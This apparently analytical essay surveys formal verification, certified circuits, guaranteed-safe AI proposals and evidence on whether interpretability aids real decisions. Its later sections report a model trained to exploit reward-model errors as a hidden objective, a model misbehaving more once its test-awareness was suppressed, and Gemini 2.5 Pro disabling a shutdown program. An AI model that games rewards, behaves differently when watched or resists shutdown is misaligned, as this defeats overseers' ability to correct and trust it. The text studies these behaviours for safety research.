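*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, but only in very small neighbourhoods of an input's embeddings. The method estimates how far the output could move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the inputs at one radius, but attacks exposed some false certificates. The researchers raised the factor to 2, which lowered the share to 40%, and found no false certificates in 450 tests. This is evidence that the method works on similar inputs, but not proof,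 because they chose the factor based on test results.

Smoothing can also be adapted to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) shows a classifier many random selections of the words in a prompt and takes a vote on whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose an attacker changes 5 words out of 100. If each selection keeps 10 words, it misses all the changed ones with probability

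C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 58%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attacker can therefore influence at most 42% of the votes, and a label that started with more than 92% keeps its majority. But a classifier that sees a tenth of a prompt will rarely be so consistent. If it sees half of the words, the probability of missing every change falls to 3%, and no majority is safe.

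The earlier SmoothLLM certificate relied on the assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack fails with high probability. That probability has to come from experiments on known attacks, and new attacks may fail less often after the same number of changes.

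### Guaranteed safe AI

All these certificates show that an output stays the same under small changes. People who worry about AI systems usually want to know whether the output will cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to seek guarantees about consequences, using three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
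- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

A proof can be about a network's output instead of the network itself. For instance, if an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the specification can require the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain security flaws. The world model then only has to describe the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A verifier can check each translation even if the system that wrote it is opaque.

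The proposal's medical example requires much more. The specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model has to describe the human body and its environment. One objection is that nobody can write such a model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe within it will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. The reply is correct, but someone still has to establish ε by observing the world, and an AI system may change the world in ways that make past observations less reliable for estimating ε.

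They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner can correct its mistakes as it goes and needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The planner's model may also be as opaque as the network it belongs to.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is to have the model list a range of possible actions and the verifier prove safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but the result depends on the range chosen. If the range includes everything a person could do with a piece of advice, almost no advice is provably harmless. A narrower range may leave out something a person actually does.

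The other main objection is that people cannot specify safety. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and a measurable substitute can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human choices does not solve this, because many preferences can explain the same choices. Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also require a formal statement of what a system should pursue. They expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

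Their strongest reply is that many useful specifications are narrow, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. Such guarantees could prevent serious harm without a general definition of harm. They don't settle what to do about a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

### When AI agents write the proofs

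When Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal, proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised work. They expected AI to take over much of it. AI agents now write very long proofs, and a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

AI can also write good verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 settled cases and had no faulty results in the main track.

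Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute help to show which parts of a safety proof agents could take over. A proof that a network-controlled machine is safe must show first that the machine is safe if the network has some property, and second that the network has this property. For collision avoidance, the first part involves the motion of two aircraft. People already write such arguments in general proof-checking software, and agents could make this much less work. The slides describe proving the second part in the same way as infeasible, because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts around which to organise a proof.

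Making proofs easier to produce does not remove this obstacle. An agent that formalises a known theorem can follow the human proof, but a trained network comes with no argument for its safety. Agents may find one, but NP-hardness gives reason to expect that some true properties of networks have no short proof. Other properties cannot be proved because they are false. Agents could still make existing verifiers more trustworthy by proving that their code is correct or by turning their results into proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require checkable proofs from every competitor.

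Another option is to replace the network with an ordinary program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests having AI write the program along with a proof that it meets its specification. He reports success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects them to rise quickly. This approach would suit a messaging app or a login system, but not yet the reading of X-rays, for which no ordinary program performs as well as a network.

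A proof checker also cannot check whether a specification matches what people meant. Suppose agents have to write a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof would be valid. Someone has to notice that the output should also contain the same items as the input. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the human work will consist of reading specifications and testing world models against reality. A hospital could already ask agents to prove that its software sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a radiologist, but to prove that the network recognises pneumonia, it would first have to define pneumonia in terms of pixels.

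## Can an explanation of a network be proved correct?

A verifier can also check an explanation. If a researcher claims that a circuit is responsible for some behaviour, the circuit should give nearly the same output as the whole network. Researchers usually test this on a sample of inputs, but the match may fail on inputs very close to the ones they tried. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to prove that the match holds for every input in a region.

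### Running a circuit beside its network

The verifier works on one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine two into one. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input x. In the copy, every activation outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. The verifier then has to prove that

‖circuit(x) − network(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the region

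where δ is the tolerance, the bars measure the distance between the two outputs, and the region consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images. For example, suppose a network's output is 2h₁ + 0.1h₂, and the circuit keeps h₁ but sets h₂ to 0. The outputs then differ by 0.1h₂. If h₂ stays between −1 and 1 throughout the region, the circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.2. If h₂ reaches 3 somewhere in the region, the circuit fails, even if h₂ was below 1 on every input the researcher tried.

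A circuit's output may also depend on which values replace the activations outside it. A second kind of query therefore gives the circuit a fixed image x and replaces the activations outside it with those the full network computes for an image z. The circuit passes if its output stays within δ of the full network's output on x for every z in a given region. This covers a continuous range of replacement values, but not those from images outside the region.

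### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a proof of agreement is informative only if the circuit leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues define four standards for how small a circuit should be, and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Here ⊕ stands for XOR. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its own components is also x₂ for every input.

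- A faithful circuit is *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one component that it cannot lose. The whole network qualifies because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
- It is *locally minimal* if removing any single component breaks it. This is true of v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, although one could remove v₂ and v₃ at the same time.
- It is *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components breaks it. The pair v₂ and v₄ qualifies, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component is enough alone.
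- It is *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit has fewer components. Here that circuit is v₁ alone.

A simple search checks the components one at a time and removes each one the circuit doesn't need. In the toy network, it removes v₆ and then can't remove any of the remaining five components, although a single component would be enough.

The search works better if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. With monotonicity, if a circuit stays faithful when a group of components is removed, it also stays faithful when any one of them is removed, so removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit passes both kinds of query at once, the replacement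 region includes the input region, and the possible replacements include every mixture of activations from different images in the replacement region.

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary. To find out by how much, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. These sets give a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the simple search matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

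### What the proofs cost

The table compares circuits found by testing sampled inputs with circuits found by proving each removal safe. Sizes are averages, counted in neurons for the handwritten digits and in image filters for the rest.

| Images | Size, sampling | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
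| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust because the method removes a component only after proving that the circuit stays robust without it. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that the certified ones were only slightly larger. The main drawback of certification is that it is slower than sampling, which took 0.23 seconds on CIFAR-10. Results for replacement activations were similar. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages were robust, and finding certified circuits of about the same size took 5,409 seconds.

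These are small vision models from the verification literature. Verification is already difficult for transformers with fewer than 100,000 weights. Here the verifier has to analyze a network and its circuit together, and repeat the analysis for every component considered for removal.

A certified circuit is a list of components with a guarantee about its output. The guarantee doesn't cover what any filter detects, so a person may learn nothing from the list. A network can also have more than one such circuit. The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

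### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit search can also find a different circuit when given different example inputs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this with a form of randomised smoothing. They delete each example with probability p, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it appears in less than 1 − τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

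If someone replaces r of the examples, a run deletes all the replaced ones with probability pʳ, and the change then has no effect on that run. A component's share of the runs can therefore move by at most 1 − pʳ. If p is 0.9 and five examples change, the limit is 41 percentage points, so a component that appeared in over 95% of runs still appears in more than half. The guarantee is statistical because the researchers estimate each share from a limited number of runs.

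The method works on larger models because it needs no verifier. On GPT-2 small, its circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than those of the ordinary search, with equal or better accuracy. But the theorem guarantees only stability, and a search that returned the same useless circuit for every set of examples would be perfectly stable.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even with faster verifiers, it would still be hard to choose among the possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study this problem for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They ask whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer on its own.

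Finding the smallest circuit is NP-complete for a single input. For all inputs at once, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. The added difficulty arises because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a disagreement on every input. Neither version becomes easy if the number of layers is limited or if a circuit close to the smallest size is good enough.

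Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is much easier. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, at some point removing one more breaks the circuit, because the full network gives the right answer and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The circuit just before that point contains one neuron it cannot lose, but it may also contain many useless ones.

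Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why common automatic methods, which also remove components one at a time, often return circuits that contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. Their hardness results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues interpret the experiments so far as evidence against this. One practical option is to translate the single-input problem into a satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist.

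### Proofs as a measure of understanding

One can test an explanation without proving it correct, by using it to prove something else and seeing how much it helps. In their work on compact proofs, Gross and colleagues used their explanation of a small transformer to shorten proofs of its accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that the program's bound is valid for any weights. The program uses the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation does not cover, which makes this a much stricter test than patching.

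An example with invented numbers shows how understanding a network can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score, where y is between 0 and 10, and another contributes −y + e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding each part separately proves only that the total is at least −10.1. Someone who knows that the second part mostly cancels the first can combine the y terms and prove that the total is at least −0.1. Gross and colleagues used a similar step, and without it one of their bounds fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

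They tried 102 proof strategies and estimated how many quantities each explanation left unexplained. Shorter proofs generally left fewer. Checking every input left about 2³⁰, the proof of 95.3% accuracy left 2¹⁴, and the shorter proof of 70.2% left 2¹³. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. For example, some proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, and their bounds were tighter for networks in which this was closer to the truth. In the clearest case, how close it was to the truth accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

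*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of this kind. But the score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The bounds of 70.2% and 34.9% came from proofs that left about the same amount unexplained, so a poor bound may result from a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation.

The main obstacle is the accumulation of small unexplained errors. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated the matrices that determine attention. Approximating the product of the matrices left a small error, but approximating each matrix separately, which would have shortened the proof, gave an error bound orders of magnitude too large, so the proof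 guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their transformer had only one layer and no MLP, and errors have more chances to accumulate in a deeper network. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates from a network's structure

ARC, the organisation behind the AlgZoo networks, works on such estimates. It wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how this could help with rare failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by running the whole model would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone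 who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. The explanation can be as long as the network's list of weights and as unreadable, because an algorithm will use it rather than a person.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieve this for networks with random weights. They start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for the activations in each layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and nobody has to run the network to find this out. Tracking how larger groups of activations vary together makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. For a network with n activations per layer and a typical error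 of ε, the time needed grows in proportion to

n² / ε² for sampling, and n / ε² for the new method

The proof applies to a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 activations, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that it still often took longer to run, because the code was not optimised for the hardware. The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples require, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, whereas N samples would usually not include a single such event.

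The accuracy result is an average over random weights, so it does not certify any particular network. The method also does not yet work for trained networks, because training can make complicated relationships between activations important, and the method leaves most of them out. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including the one with 432 weights.

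ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which counts the surprising facts that an explanation relies on. For the network with 10 weights, these facts total about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost exactly equal. To meet the standard, the total must be no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC thinks 40 plausibly qualifies.

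For larger networks, ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training, since recovering it from the finished weights may be impossible. One ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The plan can work only if finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's executive director considers this less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

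## Have these methods improved decisions about real models?

Most of the circuits and proofs described so far concern small networks that researchers built or chose for study. Hospitals, AI developers and lenders have to decide whether to rely on much larger models, or on models that vendors keep secret. There is less evidence on whether the methods help with these decisions, and some of the clearest successes came from simple techniques.

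### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by University of Michigan researchers, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

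Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 for separating patients with sepsis from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It caught only 183 cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

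The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap between the two AUROC figures to the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

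The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and is one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret. Epic kept the details private, but even someone with the weights would have needed patient records to find out that the model missed two thirds of the cases.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). For each health system, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

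| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, although it is a large collection of trees and so harder to interpret than a logistic regression. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But each hospital still has to run its own test, because the table shows that Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

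False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Its accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because it defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place such orders.

### Can explanations expose a faulty model?

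An explanation could help a doctor notice that a model relies on a shortcut. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with those from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

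Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations offset about 2.3 points of the harm from the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have done nothing or helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave much of the harm in place.

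A saliency map can accurately show what a model is using without changing a decision. In one example from the University of Michigan, the explanation highlighted bone density, a sign of age, and other features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were irrelevant, guess that the model was using age, and discount its prediction.

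### Do explanations help when the model is not rigged?

Results for ordinary models vary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in 2026, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

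Written explanations may work better than highlighted pixels. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

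Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but their other results give little support to this. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this also removed the cases where help could have mattered most.

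A third format listed five possible diagnoses. When the first was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its justification was sound.

A model's written reasoning can help a doctor even if it does not reveal what caused the model's diagnosis. If the text points out a real abnormality in a scan, the doctor can check the scan for it. But the text can only show whether the model relied on a shortcut if it is faithful to how the model reached the diagnosis.

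*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of research on joint decisions, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same results and suggests a reason. In most of the experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they could not learn when to trust the model.

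Berger and colleagues measured the difference, in standard deviations, between how well a person and a model performed together and how well the better of the two performed alone. Among experiments with explanations, the difference was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48). Only 10 of the 74 studies they counted gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. A negative figure means that the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, not that the explanations made people worse.

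If explanations need feedback to be useful, hospitals will find it hard to reproduce the benefit. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, and a doctor may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

### A search for a hidden objective

AI developers have more access to their models than doctors do, and can examine activations directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such access helps to uncover a planted flaw. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They first gave it invented documents describing these errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model went on to exploit other errors it had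 never been rewarded for exploiting.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

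The exercise shows that outsiders with good access can find a hidden objective. It is unclear how much looking inside the network helped, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the errors outright. If a model developed an unwanted objective by accident, its training data might contain nothing so explicit. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the results.

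### Interpretability in system cards

Interpretability has already changed how Anthropic read one model's safety test results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the case. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

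The subtraction showed that the 0% could not be relied on, which would have been less clear from the answers alone. The 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios were artificial and the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of the test and may have had other effects. The technique was steering, one of the simplest ways to intervene on activations, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

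Such methods became a regular part of Anthropic's assessments in 2026. In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with attribution graphs (the diagrams that circuit tracing produces) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers looked in Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed these signs to see whether its behaviour changed.

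The year's most prominent release decision did not depend on these methods. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes more specifically that anyone with access could have used the model to find unknown security flaws in nearly all major software. Evaluators can establish that a model has this ability by giving it software to attack, without explaining how it succeeds.

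Anthropic's published reasons for later releases also concern what the models can do and how they behave. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it used the results of an automated behavioural assessment to summarise the model's alignment. It judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, so it kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also cited outside testing by METR on the risk from automated AI research. Interpretability may have influenced these decisions in ways that Anthropic has not published.

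### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Developers who want to monitor a model's activations often use a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in them. One might expect sparse autoencoders to improve probes, because their features are often understandable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on autoencoder features from the language model Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five standard methods applied to the plain activations.

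Someone who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test result will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether autoencoder probes would help a person who already had the standard methods. For each task, they chose the standard method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the options. An autoencoder probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

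The researchers also tried harder conditions, in which understandable features might have had an advantage. On average, autoencoder probes brought no improvement when training examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English words rather than to the idea.

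An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. The Anthropic study used features from the whole text, whereas the probes of Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last word. When they let autoencoder probes use the whole text on 60 tasks, these probes beat the last-word baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

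Autoencoders did help the researchers notice problems in the data. A feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences led them to suspect that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong. Logistic regression on the plain activations revealed the same problem, although the feature was better at classifying the mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues add that probing is only one use of autoencoders. Even a perfect list of the concepts a model uses might not improve a probe much if simple methods already find the relevant direction.

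### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Results like these contributed to a change in approach by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it learned far more from practical tasks. It now aims to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, presents the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of this kind of work. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

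The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer, where it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

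This was a causal experiment on the input, and it was easy to run. It shows that unclear instructions were necessary for the behaviour in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the model had no tendency to resist, since a model with a slight tendency might also obey a firmer order.

The main argument for the change is that researchers can easily deceive themselves without an external test. A drop in reconstruction error looks like progress, but nobody knows how small the error has to be before an autoencoder is useful. A practical task with strong baselines shows more clearly whether it is. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, as in the search for the hidden objective, but not for studying a concept the researcher can already name.

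Critics object that a practical task can be a poor guide to the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging these tools by a chosen downstream metric. The team itself warns that a lie detector might succeed on a benchmark by recognising explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", but miss a model that plans its deception carefully. Joshi and colleagues raise the same problem in their reply to pragmatists, and the failure of the "living room" feature in French is a small example of it.

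Another objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity. One reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team concedes that this may be true and that some researchers should continue with basic science. It argues only that too many now choose such work because they enjoy it. That claim is hard to test. Researchers who accept the objection about curiosity can still compare a finished method with simple baselines.

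### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people affected by certain fully automated decisions, which can include loan refusals, a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

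The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computational step is not enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

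Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, including for decisions people make with the help of AI. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not cover much medical software, because it counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act.

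Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main requirements for the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. However, Chapter III contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so people could dispute whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Chapter III also contains the duty to build such systems so that their users can interpret the output, so a bank might owe an explanation before its supplier has to make one possible. The right under the GDPR already applies.

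### Could any of the methods meet these duties?

Counterfactual explanations come closest to what the Court described. A bank could tell the applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 22 that it would have approved the loan if her savings had been 40. But a model with hundreds of inputs may have many such counterfactuals, and the bank could choose a convenient one that leaves out the most important factor. A single changed input may also reveal little about the "principles" the bank applied. The explanation would be more informative if it came with a guarantee, like those on explanation cards, about which other changes would leave the advice valid.

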